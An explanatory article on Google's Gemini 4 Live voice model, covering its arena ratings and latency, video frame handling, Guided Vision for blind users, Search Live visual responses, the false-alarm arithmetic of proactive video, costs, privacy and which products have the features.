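Plain Gemini 3.8 Live is rated 1,063, 114 points above Gemini 4 Live. By the Elo formula, people should choose the older, slower model about 66% of the time. A new model's rating can be quite uncertain, because the firm publishes it after as few as 100 appearances if the interval is no wider than 75 points either way. But even an interval that wide would put Gemini 4 Live between 874 and 1,024, below the older model's rating.

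| Model and setting | Arena rating | Time to first audio | Task success in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 1,078 | 0.96 s | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1,063 | 1.18 s | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 1,063 | 2.99 s | 73.1% |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 1,051 | 0.80 s | 93.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 984 | 1.34 s | 88.3% |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 949 | 0.39 s | 90.8% |
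| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 927 | 1.35 s | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 816 | 0.79 s | 29.5% |

When Artificial Analysis launched the arena in August, it observed that ratings generally rose as time to first audio fell, and suggested that responsiveness contributes to preference. Among its examples, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the minimal setting came first and started in 0.96 seconds, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus came last and took 1.54 seconds. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high setting came second in August, even though it takes about three seconds to start. Gemini 4 Live is now a large exception of the opposite kind, with a rating much lower than its speed would suggest.

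Speed may still matter, since the models also differ in voice, wording and much else, and any of these could hide its effect. In the conversations the firm reviewed in August, the preferred models also tended to sound more natural and produce fewer odd noises. To isolate speed, the firm would have to run the same model with the same voice and vary only the delay.

Gemini 4 Live's habit of talking while it thinks may explain its rating. Extended Thinking does this too, and the two have the lowest ratings among Google's models on the leaderboard. People who ask for the pool's opening hours may not want to hear "Let me..." before every reply. A high thinking level alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has nearly the same rating at high as at minimal. This is a guess from a handful of models, and a difference in voices could produce the same pattern.

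In the arena, plain Gemini 3.8 Live completed 94.6% of its tool tasks and Gemini 4 Live completed 90.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the longer calls of τ-Voice 2.0, the new model's score is more than twice the older model's. A developer may pay more for high thinking and gain nothing on bookings and simple orders, but the improvement is large on calls that involve company policy and many steps.

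## What can the model see, and what does it show?

Users can ask Gemini 4 Live about pictures from a phone camera or shared screen, as they could with Google's earlier live models. The new visual responses in Search Live show text and pictures on the user's screen.

Analyzing a camera feed and responding with visuals are separate features. Someone can point a phone at a drill and get a purely spoken answer, or ask about drills with the camera off and get a comparison on screen. Launch reports tend to combine the two features. AlternativeTo, for instance, covers both in a single sentence.

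### How does video reach the model?

The Live API handles video as a series of still pictures, or frames. The app takes a frame from the camera or screen, compresses it as a JPEG and sends it over the same connection as the sound. In March 2026, Google Cloud gave the rate as one frame a second. Its *Send audio and video streams* gives the same rate and recommends frames of 768 by 768 pixels.

Neither AlternativeTo nor McNeal gives a frame rate for Gemini 4 Live. The new model uses the same interface as the old ones, so the rate is most likely still one frame a second, but Google may have raised it to make proactive video work better. The calculations below assume one frame a second.

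The app chooses when to take each picture, so the frame rate also depends on the app. According to LiveKit's guide *Gemini Live API*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Live, the company's voice-agent software by default sends one frame a second while the user speaks and one every three seconds otherwise.

Google's own sample code runs slightly slower than one frame a second, because it waits a full second after sending each picture. (It also squeezes every picture into a square without cropping it, so the lettering in a widescreen shot comes out too narrow. A developer who wants the model to read labels would do better to shrink the picture in proportion.)

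One reason to keep the rate low is that pictures take up a lot of the model's memory. The blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes older Google documentation on uploaded files, in which each frame takes 258 tokens and each second of sound takes 32. With some labelling added, a second of video at one frame per second comes to about 300 tokens. This would fill a Gemini 4 Live session, which is limited to 128,000 tokens, in about seven minutes unless the app discarded older material. At ten frames per second, the session would fill in less than a minute. These times are approximate because newer models use different numbers of tokens per picture.

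Developers can also choose a low, medium or high resolution. A lower resolution saves tokens and time but loses detail, which matters for small print. If an image 768 pixels wide covers 30 centimetres, a letter one millimetre tall gets about two and a half pixels, too few to read. If the user moves the phone closer, so that the image covers only 10 centimetres, the same letter gets nearly eight pixels and is probably legible.

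### What can the model miss between frames?

The model can't receive a change in front of the camera until the app takes its next picture. At one frame a second, that wait is between zero and one second, and half a second on average. At LiveKit's slower rate for a silent user, the average wait is 1.5 seconds. Compression, the network and the model's own processing add further delay.

The model can miss a short event altogether. If an event lasts *d* seconds and the app takes a picture every *T* seconds, the chance that at least one picture includes the event is:

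Chance of capture = *d* ÷ *T* (or 100% if *d* is longer than *T*)

| Length of the event | One frame a second | One frame every three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 20% | 7% |
| 0.5 seconds | 50% | 17% |
| 1 second | 100% | 33% |
| 3 seconds | 100% | 100% |

Even when a picture catches the event, the model may not be able to tell what happened. A single frame of a glass in mid-air doesn't show whether someone dropped it or threw it. The model can also miss repeated events. If a router light blinks once a second and the app takes exactly one picture a second, the light will be on in every picture or off in every picture, so the model has no visual evidence that it blinks.

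Google's documentation for uploaded files warns that "details of fast action sequences may be lost" at one frame a second, and suggests slowing the clip down. A user can't slow down a live feed but can sometimes repeat the action.

The 0.39-second response time comes from a test without pictures, so it excludes the wait for a frame and the time the model needs to process it.

The wait for a frame rarely matters when the user asks about something that stays still. If someone asks what is on a shelf, the app has been sending pictures of the shelf throughout the question, and it has an 80% chance of taking another during the default 0.8-second silence afterward. The delay matters more when the user changes something and immediately asks about it. Someone who opens a boiler valve and asks "Is the pressure correct now?" may get an answer based on a picture taken while the needle was still moving.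 The delay also matters for proactive video, where the model is supposed to speak in response to the change itself.

### What could Gemini Live already do with a camera?

In May 2024, Google demonstrated Project Astra, which answered questions about a live camera view. PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini update that can tell you live what it sees* reported the first rollout in Gemini Live nearly a year later, after a user noticed the feature on a Xiaomi phone. The feature worked with the phone's screen as well as its camera.

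The feature was first available to owners of a Pixel 9 or Galaxy S25 and to paying subscribers with other Android phones, according to heise online's *Google Gemini Live*. Google suggested pointing the camera at a blocked drain or a faulty record player and asking what was wrong. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* announced free camera and screen sharing for everyone on Android and iOS.

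In August 2025, Google introduced "visual guidance", which lets Gemini Live also mark things on the screen, starting with the Pixel 10. TechRadar's *Gemini Live can now coordinate your outfit* describes arrows or circles that pick out the right object in the camera view, such as the correct tool for a job. This visual output only adds marks to what the camera shows, while the visual responses in Search Live contain new text and pictures and don't require the camera to be on.

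Google also kept changing the model behind the camera feature. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things* reported Google's claim that Gemini 3.5 Live would process live visuals better than Gemini 3.1 Live, but gave no test results. When Gemini 4 Live came out, people had been asking Gemini Live about their surroundings for more than a year and a half. The launch reports don't include any score for how well the new model understands pictures, so it isn't clear whether its vision has improved.

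### What is Guided Vision, and does it need the new model?

Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision people, describes what the camera shows and tells the user how to move the phone to get a better picture. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, gives "pan right", "tilt down" and "step back" as examples of what a user might hear.

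Blind people could already point a phone at something and ask Gemini about it, as Guide Dogs' *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment* explains. But the answer depends on the picture, and the spoken cues help people who can't see the screen and may not know that half the label is out of frame.

Suppose someone holds up a milk carton and asks for the expiry date, but the date is on the top and the camera is facing the side. Gemini can ask them to tilt the phone until the date comes into view, and then read it out. Keverenge's other examples include finding a dropped earbud, identifying the controls on an appliance and matching the colours of clothes.

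Google launched Guided Vision on 1 October 2026, two months before Gemini 4 Live, so the feature doesn't depend on the new model. Keverenge doesn't name the model behind it, but Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, reported in September that Gemini Live had moved to Extended Thinking. Guided Vision therefore probably started on that model. It may now run on Gemini 4 Live, since Google has brought the new model to the Gemini app, but none of the launch reports mentions a change to Guided Vision.

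A faster model could still help, because cues go out of date while the user moves. If a picture waits half a second on average and the reply starts 0.39 seconds after the model receives it, a cue reaches the user at least 0.89 seconds after the view it describes. Someone turning the phone at 30 degrees a second will have turned it another 27 degrees by then. A typical phone camera held upright has a horizontal field of view of only about 50 degrees, so an object that was in the middle of the picture will have left it. If the reply takes 1.35 seconds to start, as it did with Extended Thinking set to high, the phone will have turned about 55 degrees. The user can avoid the problem by moving in small steps and pausing for the next cue.

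Google developed Guided Vision with Aira, a service that provides visual assistance to blind people, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part. Keverenge's report has no figures for how often the descriptions were right. A blind user who hears the wrong expiry date may have no easy way to check it, whereas a sighted user can often spot the mistake by looking.

Google warns people not to use Guided Vision to navigate or detect obstacles, and says it can't replace a white cane, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026). The frame rate alone would justify the warning. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 0.7 metres during the average wait for a new frame and 1.4 metres during the longest, before the model starts to process it.

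### What appears on the screen in Search Live?

At its US launch, Search Live already showed a row of web results that the user could swipe through, according to 9to5Google. Google also offered a transcript of the spoken answer. The user had to open a link or read the transcript to see the details.

Search Live composes its visual responses for the particular question. In the launch post, quoted in *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4* (Schwartz, 2026), Google describes on-screen text and visuals "generated in real time alongside the audio response". Its examples are product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions. Web links remain available, and the user can keep talking while the material is on screen. Schwartz also includes a demonstration clip in which Search Live answers spoken questions with sound and pictures together.

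Visual responses are a little older than Gemini 4 Live. In *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Diaz (2026) reported in November that the Hydrogen model had brought them to Google Search. In December, Gemini 4 Live added them to spoken conversations.

Showing information on screen is useful for comparisons. Suppose someone asks for the price, weight, battery life and noise level of three vacuum cleaners. At four words per fact and 2.5 words a second, reading out all 12 facts would take about 19 seconds, and by the end most listeners would have forgotten the beginning. With the facts on screen, they can quickly find the lightest model while listening to the recommendation. The screen could save far more time here than the 0.79 seconds Google has cut from the delay before the reply.

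How much time the visuals save depends on when they appear, which the launch reports don't specify. "Alongside" could mean that a table appears with the first word or several seconds into the answer. A price comparison will often appear after the speech starts, because Search has to find current prices first.

It also isn't clear which part of the system makes the visuals. According to TrustList, Gemini 4 Live produces only sound and text, so it doesn't draw them directly. It may write text that the Google app turns into a table or card, or another part of Search may build the visuals separately. In the second case, the voice could give one closing time for a shop while the screen shows another.

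It's unclear whether developers can add the same visuals to their own apps. AlternativeTo lists visual responses among the new features for developers, but the sentence Schwartz quotes from Google mentions them only after the phrase "for developers", which follows voice replication and proactive video, so the phrase may not apply to them. Developers can still build something similar by having the model call a function that displays a card.

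Neither Schwartz nor McNeal reports an accuracy test of the visual responses. A wrong price in a neat table may be more convincing than the same price spoken aloud, and it stays on the screen. But the web links make the price easier to check for a user who is looking at the screen.

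## How does proactive video decide when to speak, and how reliable can it be?

The launch coverage of Gemini 4 Live doesn't explain how proactive video decides when to speak, and it gives no error rates. In published research on similar systems, the model usually decides whether to speak each time it receives a new video frame. It makes thousands of these decisions an hour, and nearly all should be to stay silent, so even a small error rate produces a lot of unnecessary speech.

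### What does a developer have to do?

According to 凤凰网, developers can manually turn on proactive video in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, or use a preview of it in the Live API. The app's user must give permission before the model can access a camera or a shared screen.

The app then sends pictures as it would for any live video, but the developer also has to tell the model what counts as relevant, most likely in the session's written instructions. "Tell me if anything changes" would be a poor instruction because a passing shadow or a shaky hand also changes the picture. "Tell me when a parcel appears on the doorstep" is much easier to check against a picture.

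Google's guide to the Live API listed no setting for proactive video in October, but some of its limits probably still apply, including the maximum of one video frame a second. Sessions with sound and video ended after two minutes by default, compared with 15 minutes for sound alone. Google offers ways to extend sessions indefinitely, and anyone who wants the model to watch a front door for an hour will need them.

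The model's memory stays the same size however long the session lasts. By the estimate in the previous section, pictures and sound fill it in about seven minutes, after which the app has to discard older material. The model can still detect a parcel that arrives after an hour, because the parcel is in the latest picture. It may not be able to detect whether someone has moved a vase since the start of the session, because the first pictures are gone.

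Developers can make the memory last longer by lowering the picture resolution, though the pictures lose some detail. If each picture took 64 tokens instead of 258, and each second of sound still took 32, the same 128,000 tokens would last about 22 minutes.

Developers could already build a simpler version of proactive video with Gemini 3.8 Live. For example, an app can run separate detection software as a background function that returns a result only when it finds a parcel. Google's guide lists three ways for the model to handle the result: interrupt whatever it is doing, wait until the conversation is idle, or take in the information silently. Extended Thinking doesn't support this choice. A developer can test a parcel detector on thousands of pictures and adjust its sensitivity, but it will only find parcels. With proactive video, the developer can describe almost any event in words, but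 the launch reports mention no sensitivity control.

### How is it different from proactive audio?

Proactive audio is an older option that makes the model speak less often. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes it as a preview feature that has the model respond only to "queries directed to the device".

Developers turn it on with a true-or-false setting, `proactive_audio`. According to LiveKit, the setting is off by default and doesn't work with Gemini 3.1 models. It is the only setting listed under "proactivity" in *Gemini.Types.Live.ProactivityConfig*, part of the documentation for GeminiEx, an independent programming library. The documentation says the model can "stay silent if the user did not make a request", which is almost the opposite of what proactive video is for.

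Developers could easily confuse proactive video with the earlier option because both are called "proactive". LiveKit's *Gemini Realtime Agent with Live Vision*, sample code for an agent that can see video, has "proactivity enabled", but it uses the earlier option. A developer who copies it will get a model that can see and can ignore side remarks, but the option's documentation doesn't suggest that the model will speak when the picture changes.

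Proactive audio is also an easier problem, because the model only has to decide whether to respond when it hears someone speak, while a model that watches video has to decide all the time. If people in a room make 200 remarks an hour to each other and the model wrongly answers 1% of them, it interrupts twice an hour.

An app could need both options at once, for instance to warn a cook about a smoking pan without joining the family's conversation. It is unclear from the launch reports whether the two options work together on Gemini 4 Live.

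### Why is it hard to choose the right moment?

With proactive video, the model must use the images and a standing instruction, which the user may have given half an hour earlier, to work out when to speak and what to say. In an ordinary spoken exchange, it speaks in response to a request the user has just made.

The choice depends on how likely it is that a remark is warranted, and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a remark is warranted now, *B* the benefit of making it if it is, and *C* the cost of making it if it isn't. Speaking is worthwhile when:

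*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a warning about a smoking pan does 99 times as much good as a needless interruption does harm, the model should speak once it estimates more than a 1% chance that the pan is smoking. If the ratio is only three to one for news of a parcel, the model should wait until it estimates more than a 25% chance that the parcel has arrived. The two tasks need different thresholds, which is one reason the developer's instructions matter.

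The consequences also depend on the situation. A needless remark is a small nuisance to someone sitting on a sofa, but it is more serious for a blind person at a road crossing, who may be listening for traffic.

Waiting usually makes the model more certain, but a later remark is less useful. When milk starts to rise in a pan, one frame may not show whether it will boil over. The next frame, a second later, will make this clearer, but by then there may be no time to move the pan.

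The model must also avoid repeating itself. A parcel that arrives at noon is still in view at 12:05, but the user wants to hear about it only once, so the model needs a record of what it has already said.

That record can be wrong if the user interrupts, because the session's history keeps speech that had reached the app but hadn't played. If someone starts talking just as the model begins to say "The pan is smoking", the history may contain a warning that nobody heard, and the model may not repeat it. A developer can reduce this risk by also showing urgent warnings on screen or having the app ask the user to confirm them.

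### How many false alarms would there be in an hour?

If the model decides once a second whether to speak, it makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If ten events in that hour each call for one remark, silence is correct for the other 3,590 decisions. A 1% false-alarm rate on those decisions would produce about 36 needless remarks.

If it also catches nine of the ten events, it speaks 45 times in the hour, or once every 80 seconds on average, and 36 of those remarks are false alarms. A user who hears four false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore all the alerts or turn the feature off.

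In general, if the model makes *D* decisions, *N* of them at real events, and has a catch rate *R* and a false-alarm rate *F*, then:

Share of remarks that are warranted = (*R* × *N*) ÷ (*R* × *N* + *F* × (*D* − *N*))

With ten events an hour and a catch rate of 90%, the share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False alarms per decision | Needless remarks an hour | Share of remarks that are warranted |
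|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 20% |
| 0.25% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 71% |
| 0.03% | 1.1 | 89% |

For about nine in ten remarks to be warranted, the model can raise a false alarm in only about three of every 10,000 quiet seconds. Rarer events make this harder. If only one real event occurs in the hour, as will often be the case for a doorstep camera, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that about 2% of the remarks are warranted.

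Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because a useless model that never speaks makes the right choice in 99.7% of its decisions, compared with 99.0% for the model in the example.

One remedy is to speak only when two pictures in a row seem to show the event. If errors in the two pictures were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, or about one needless remark every three hours. The model would catch 81% of events instead of 90%, and each remark would come a second later. The real improvement would be smaller because errors tend to persist. For example, a coat on a chair that looks like a person in one picture will usually look like a person in the next.

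For the same reason, 36 false alarms may be an overestimate for some scenes. If the model mistakes the coat for a person for 30 seconds but mentions it only once, the user hears one false alarm instead of 30. But a moving camera keeps bringing new objects into view that the model could mistake for people. The example shows how demanding the task is, but it can't be used to predict Gemini 4 Live's behaviour, because Google may not have the model decide once a second and the model's actual error rate isn't public.

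An app can limit the damage itself, for example by discarding any remark that comes within 20 seconds of the last one, or by playing a quiet tone for minor events and speaking only for urgent ones. But strictly enforcing a minimum gap between remarks is risky, because a false alarm about a coat could block a real warning about a pan.

### How do research systems make the choice?

Researchers have published several methods for deciding when to speak. In *VideoLLM-online* (2024), Chen, Lv and colleagues trained a language model to predict, after every video frame, either a marker that means silence or the first word of a remark. If it predicts a word, it finishes the sentence. Otherwise, it moves on to the next frame.

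To train such a model, researchers need videos that show when to speak as well as what to say. Chen and colleagues made theirs by taking timestamped notes that people had written about existing videos and turning them into conversations. The finished system could process a five-minute clip at more than ten frames a second on one A100, a data-centre chip. The Live API accepted only one frame a second in October, so a model could already make these decisions quickly enough in 2024.

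Deciding correctly is harder, partly because silence is the right choice for most training frames, which biases the model towards it. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues had the model speak whenever the probability it assigned to silence fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the model speaks when that probability is 0.65, even though silence is still more likely. A higher threshold makes the model catch more events but also raise more false alarms.

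In *VideoLLM Knows When to Speak* (2024), Wang, Meng and colleagues present MMDuet, a model that decides when to speak by giving each frame two scores, one for how much new information it contains and one for how relevant it is to the user's question. This helps if the user asks to be told when a parcel arrives, because a parcel left on the doorstep is relevant in every frame but new only when it first appears.

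A model can also miss things while it is talking. *Dispider* (2025), by Qian, Ding and colleagues, separates watching, deciding and replying so that the system can keep processing the video while it answers. A voice assistant needs something similar, since even a short remark lasts two or three seconds.

Thresholds are awkward to set by hand, and people often disagree about the exact second at which a remark should start. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in *MMDuet2* (2025). Their model writes either a reply or a statement that it has none. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct and timely replies without having to label the ideal moment for each one. They trained the model on 52,000 videos, and its replies were better timed and of higher quality than those of earlier proactive models.

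Google may use one of these methods or something quite different. Neither 凤凰网 nor McNeal describes how the model decides when to speak, so developers will have to test how it responds to a given instruction.

### How well do models do in tests?

*OVO-Bench* (2025) tests how well models understand a video while it is still playing. It has 12 kinds of task and 644 videos. Some questions are about what has already happened or what is happening now. Others require the model to wait for later events before it answers, such as when it has to count a repeated action, follow the steps of a procedure or wait for enough clues.

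On these waiting tasks, people scored 92.9% on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 57.2%. The model did worst at counting repeated actions, where it scored 35.5%. These scores show that waiting for the right moment was hard for one of the best models of its time. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations older than Gemini 4 Live, so its scores can't be used to judge what the new model can do.

The waiting tasks in OVO-Bench are also easier than real proactive video in one respect, because the model never has to speak unprompted. The test program asks the model the question repeatedly as the video plays and checks whether each answer is right for that moment. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the model can decide for itself when to speak.

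*ProactiveVideoQA* (2025), by Wang, Meng and colleagues, comes closer. The model gets a question, then watches the video and replies whenever it has something to report. The videos include first-person recordings, television series and surveillance-style footage of unusual events.

The score depends on both what the model says and when it says it. A grader rates how good the replies have been up to each point in the video, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. In a simplified example, a full answer is possible from the start of a ten-second window. A correct reply after two seconds is in place for eight of the ten seconds and scores 0.8, while the same reply after eight seconds scores 0.2. Wang and colleagues found that this measure agreed with people's preferences better than earlier measures did.

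Rewarding early replies makes sense for events in a short clip. It is less useful for the doorstep camera, where the main question is how often the model speaks during hours when nothing happens. To measure that, a tester would need long, mostly uneventful recordings with the times of the few real events marked in advance. The tester could then publish the share of events the model caught, the number of needless remarks per hour and the delay before each warranted remark. None of the launch coverage reports such a test of Gemini 4 Live.

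### What is Aira testing?

The only trial of proactive video that Google has described is with Aira, whose human interpreters help blind and low-vision people by describing what their cameras show. According to 凤凰网, Aira is running a small test of a prototype that identifies objects entering the camera's view and speaks when new details appear. 凤凰网 doesn't give the number of testers or any results.

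Keverenge mentions more than 1,000 Aira testers, but they worked on Guided Vision, a separate project, so that number doesn't indicate how many people have tried proactive video.

Blind users have a clear reason to want proactive video, because someone who can't see a bus arrive doesn't know when to ask about it. With an ordinary assistant, they have to keep asking "Is there a bus yet?" and may miss one that comes and goes between questions. Proactive video could let them ask once and wait.

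The trial runs in parallel with Aira's human service. This could mean that an interpreter watches the same video as the model, or only that testers can still call an interpreter as usual. An interpreter who watches the same video can correct a wrong description immediately and record events the model missed. If no interpreter is watching, a blind tester may notice many of the false alarms but few of the misses, because nothing alerts them to the missed events.

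Even good results from a small trial would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the model caught 18 of 20 real events, its catch rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. Ten hours without a needless remark would still be compatible with a long-run rate of about one every three hours. To rule out rare but dangerous mistakes, Aira would need hundreds or thousands of hours of use.

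### What have blind users found with other live video assistants?

Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar product in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance for People who are Blind or Visually Impaired*. Eight blind or visually impaired people used ChatGPT's voice mode with live video in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places. Their tasks included finding objects and recognising landmarks.

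ChatGPT gave useful guidance and answers when the scene stayed still, but it did much worse when things were moving and the participants needed a running description. Proactive video is meant to fill this gap. Chang and colleagues concluded that designers need to work out when an assistant should step in, beyond taking turns with the user.

Better timing would solve only part of the problem. ChatGPT also gave wrong distances and directions, described things that weren't there, and sometimes assumed the participants could see. It tended to agree with them too readily. The participants used it only to supplement their usual ways of getting around.

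Some of these faults are worse in a proactive assistant. A user who asks a question knows what the answer is supposed to be about, but an unprompted "There's a chair on your left" arrives without that context. If the chair is really on the right, the user may walk into it. Someone who has asked for warnings about obstacles could also take the assistant's silence to mean that the path is clear, when the model has missed something.

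*WorldScribe* (2024), an earlier system by Chang, Liu and Guo, continuously describes a blind user's surroundings and adapts to the situation. It gives short descriptions while the scene is changing quickly and longer ones when it settles. It gives priority to things the user has asked about, speaks louder in noisy places and pauses when a conversation starts. In a study with blind users and a separate technical evaluation, its descriptions were fairly accurate and arrived in real time.

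WorldScribe avoids part of the problem of deciding when to speak because its users want constant description, so a remark about something minor isn't necessarily a false alarm. Proactive video, however, is meant to speak only when something relevant changes. A user exploring a new room might prefer constant description, but the same user waiting for a bus would probably prefer silence until it comes.

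### What would an hour of watching cost?

Faisal says Gemini 4 Live costs roughly $0.023 per minute of active audio, which works out to about $1.38 for an hour of conversation. Faisal also cites a comparison by the news site VentureBeat, in which OpenAI's voice service costs about three times as much and the service from ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, costs about 3.5 times as much.

An hour of watching is a different workload, with thousands of pictures and very little speech. Its picture cost is:

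Picture cost = pictures sent × tokens per picture × price per token

At one picture a second and 258 tokens per picture, the app sends about 929,000 picture tokens an hour. The launch reports don't give a price, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, an hour of pictures would cost $0.93, or $0.23 at 64 tokens per picture. LiveKit warns that Gemini 3 models use more tokens per picture by default than Gemini 2.5 models. Since Gemini 4 Live is reportedly built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, developers should check the resolution setting before they leave a camera running.

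The remarks themselves are cheap. If the model speaks 45 times for three seconds each, it produces just over two minutes of speech, which costs about five cents at Faisal's rate.

The bill could be much larger if Google charges for the model's whole memory each time it speaks. With 100,000 tokens in memory and the same assumed price, every remark would cost another ten cents. The 45 remarks in the false-alarm example would then add $4.50, including $3.60 for the 36 that nobody needed.

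Reasoning could add to the cost. At the high thinking level, Artificial Analysis spent $4.15 per hour of input audio, three times the $1.38 that the per-minute price suggests. An hour of mostly quiet watching may need much less reasoning than the spoken puzzles in that test, depending on whether the model reasons before every decision or only when something seems to have changed. A developer can find out by running a ten-minute session and reading the token counts that the Live API reports with the model's responses.

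The cheapest approach may be to send fewer pictures. An app on the device could compare each picture with the previous one and send it to Google only if enough has changed. A camera facing an empty doorstep would then cost very little for most of the day. This would also keep most pictures off Google's servers.

### What happens to the video?

Proactive video only works if the camera or screen share stays on while nobody is asking anything, whereas an ordinary question about a camera view may take less than a minute. At one picture a second, an hour of video produces 3,600 pictures. The user may well have forgotten that the camera or screen share is on when something private comes into view, such as a bank letter on a table or a message that pops up on the screen.

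The permission that 凤凰网 describes comes from the user and doesn't cover the other people in the picture, who may not know that a phone propped up on a kitchen counter is sending pictures to Google. A visitor can usually tell when someone is holding up a phone to film. It is harder to notice a camera that is simply on, especially one built into glasses. An app could help by showing a clear signal on the device for as long as it is using the camera.

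Google normally stores video that people share with Gemini Live in their Gemini Apps Activity, the record of their Gemini use, according to *Google could be working on an incognito upgrade for Gemini Live* (Schenck, 2026). Gemini has temporary chats for people who don't want a lasting record, but in September these didn't work with Live.

Google may be planning an alternative. Schenck reported on 17 September that version 17.59.17 of the Google app for Android contained the title "Ephemeral Video Mode in Live" and a one-line description of a setting for video input. Based on these two short pieces of text, Schenck suggests that Gemini would process the video as usual and keep no record of it afterwards. Google may never release the feature.

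Even with an ephemeral mode, Google's servers would still receive the pictures in order to process them, and bystanders still wouldn't have agreed to that. The code that Schenck found concerns Gemini Live, the consumer feature, whereas Google has so far offered proactive video to developers through AI Studio and the Live API. In an app built on the Live API, the developer may keep a separate copy of the video, which a setting in Google's own app wouldn't affect. Users of such an app would need to check the developer's privacy policy as well as Google's.

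## Which apps and devices have these features?

As of 6 December 2026, people can use Gemini 4 Live in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google is still adding it to Search Live, and the first glasses with the model go on sale on 10 December. Google has described visual responses only for Search Live and offered proactive video only to developers. Google Home speakers and displays are getting a faster Gemini Live, but it is unconfirmed whether that version runs on Gemini 4 Live.

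The table follows the wording of Google's launch post, which Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* reprints. "Not announced" means Google's post doesn't list that feature for that product.

| Product | Faster speech | Visual responses | Proactive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Available | Not announced | Not announced |
| Search Live | Rolling out | Rolling out | Not announced |
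| Antigravity | Available, as a preview | Not announced | Not announced |
| AI Studio | Preview, rolling out | Not announced | Available through a switch |
| Live API | Preview, rolling out | Not announced | Preview |
| Gemini for business | Planned, no date | Not announced | Not announced |
| Eyewear | Planned for 10 December | Not announced | Not announced |
| Google Home devices | Not announced (a faster Gemini Live is rolling out, model unknown) | Not announced | Not announced |

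A preview is a version that developers can already use but that Google may still change.

### What do people get in the Gemini app?

On 2 December, launch day, Google described Gemini 4 Live as "already available" in the Gemini app, where it runs Gemini Live. Google offers it to "everyone" and does not mention a subscription or a list of countries.

For these users, the best speed comparison is probably with Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which Li reported powered Gemini Live from September. If Google used the high thinking level in the app before and still does, each reply now starts about 0.96 seconds sooner (after 0.39 seconds instead of 1.35). Google hasn't said which thinking level the app used with either model, so the difference could be smaller.

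Users can also choose new voices in the app's voice picker, with local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. The library of more than 2,000 voices is only for developers.

In September, Google also brought Extended Thinking to Gmail and to Keep, its note-taking app. The launch post for Gemini 4 Live mentions neither app, so their voice features may still run on the older model.

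### What can developers do by voice in Antigravity?

Gemini 4 Live runs the voice mode in Antigravity's desktop app and command-line version. A developer can discuss a plan aloud, start a task that changes many files and listen to progress reports while AI agents do the work.

Suppose a developer asks the agents to rename a function that appears in 40 files. Halfway through, the developer can interrupt to say that the test files should keep the old name, and the agents can adjust without starting again. The developer can approve routine steps by voice but has to click to approve high-impact actions. This is a sensible precaution, because a microphone can easily pick up a "yes" meant for a colleague.

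If the agents need ten minutes to edit and test the 40 files, a reply that begins 0.79 seconds sooner barely changes when they finish. The faster start matters more when the developer interrupts to correct the agents, since each correction takes at least one spoken exchange.

### Does Search Live already have the new model?

Some Search Live users may have Gemini 4 Live, but Google hasn't finished the rollout. Schwartz wrote on launch day that the model was "already powering" Search Live, while 凤凰网 reported that it was still arriving there. Google's launch post supports 凤凰网's report, since a single sentence there describes the model as already available in Antigravity and the Gemini app but "rolling out in Search".

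Google says the Search Live update is rolling out worldwide "over the coming weeks" and gives no end date. Schwartz's report gives the same timetable. Gradual rollouts usually reach some accounts before others, so someone who opens Search Live today could still be talking to Gemini 3.8, which Schwartz says it used before.

The "coming weeks" sentence is about the visual responses, so it isn't clear whether an account gets the faster voice at the same time or earlier. If someone asks aloud about three vacuum cleaners and a comparison written for that question appears during the spoken answer, the account has the update. If only web links appear, the account may have the new voice without the visuals, or neither.

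### Who can use proactive video?

Developers can use a preview of proactive video in the Live API. People can also try it without writing software by switching it on in AI Studio, which runs in a web browser. Google hasn't announced it for any of its consumer apps.

Other companies could bring proactive video to the public first by building it into their own apps. Aira has a prototype but is testing it only with people it calls trusted testers. In Google's demonstration, the prototype describes the surroundings, detects a dropped cloth and identifies pieces of clothing as they come into view.

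Google also reports that Gemini 4 Live leads "among reported scores of streaming-capable systems" on two public tests of proactive video, according to Releasebot's copy of the post. ProactiveVideoQA rewards correct replies that come early, and OmniInteract tests question-and-answer exchanges about video as it arrives. The comparison excludes any system whose makers haven't published a score, and it doesn't include how often the model speaks needlessly.

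Custom voice replication is available only to projects at Tier 3, one of the usage levels of Google's programming interface, and Google checks that the voice's owner has given spoken consent. Businesses that buy Gemini through Google's enterprise service will get Gemini 4 Live "soon".

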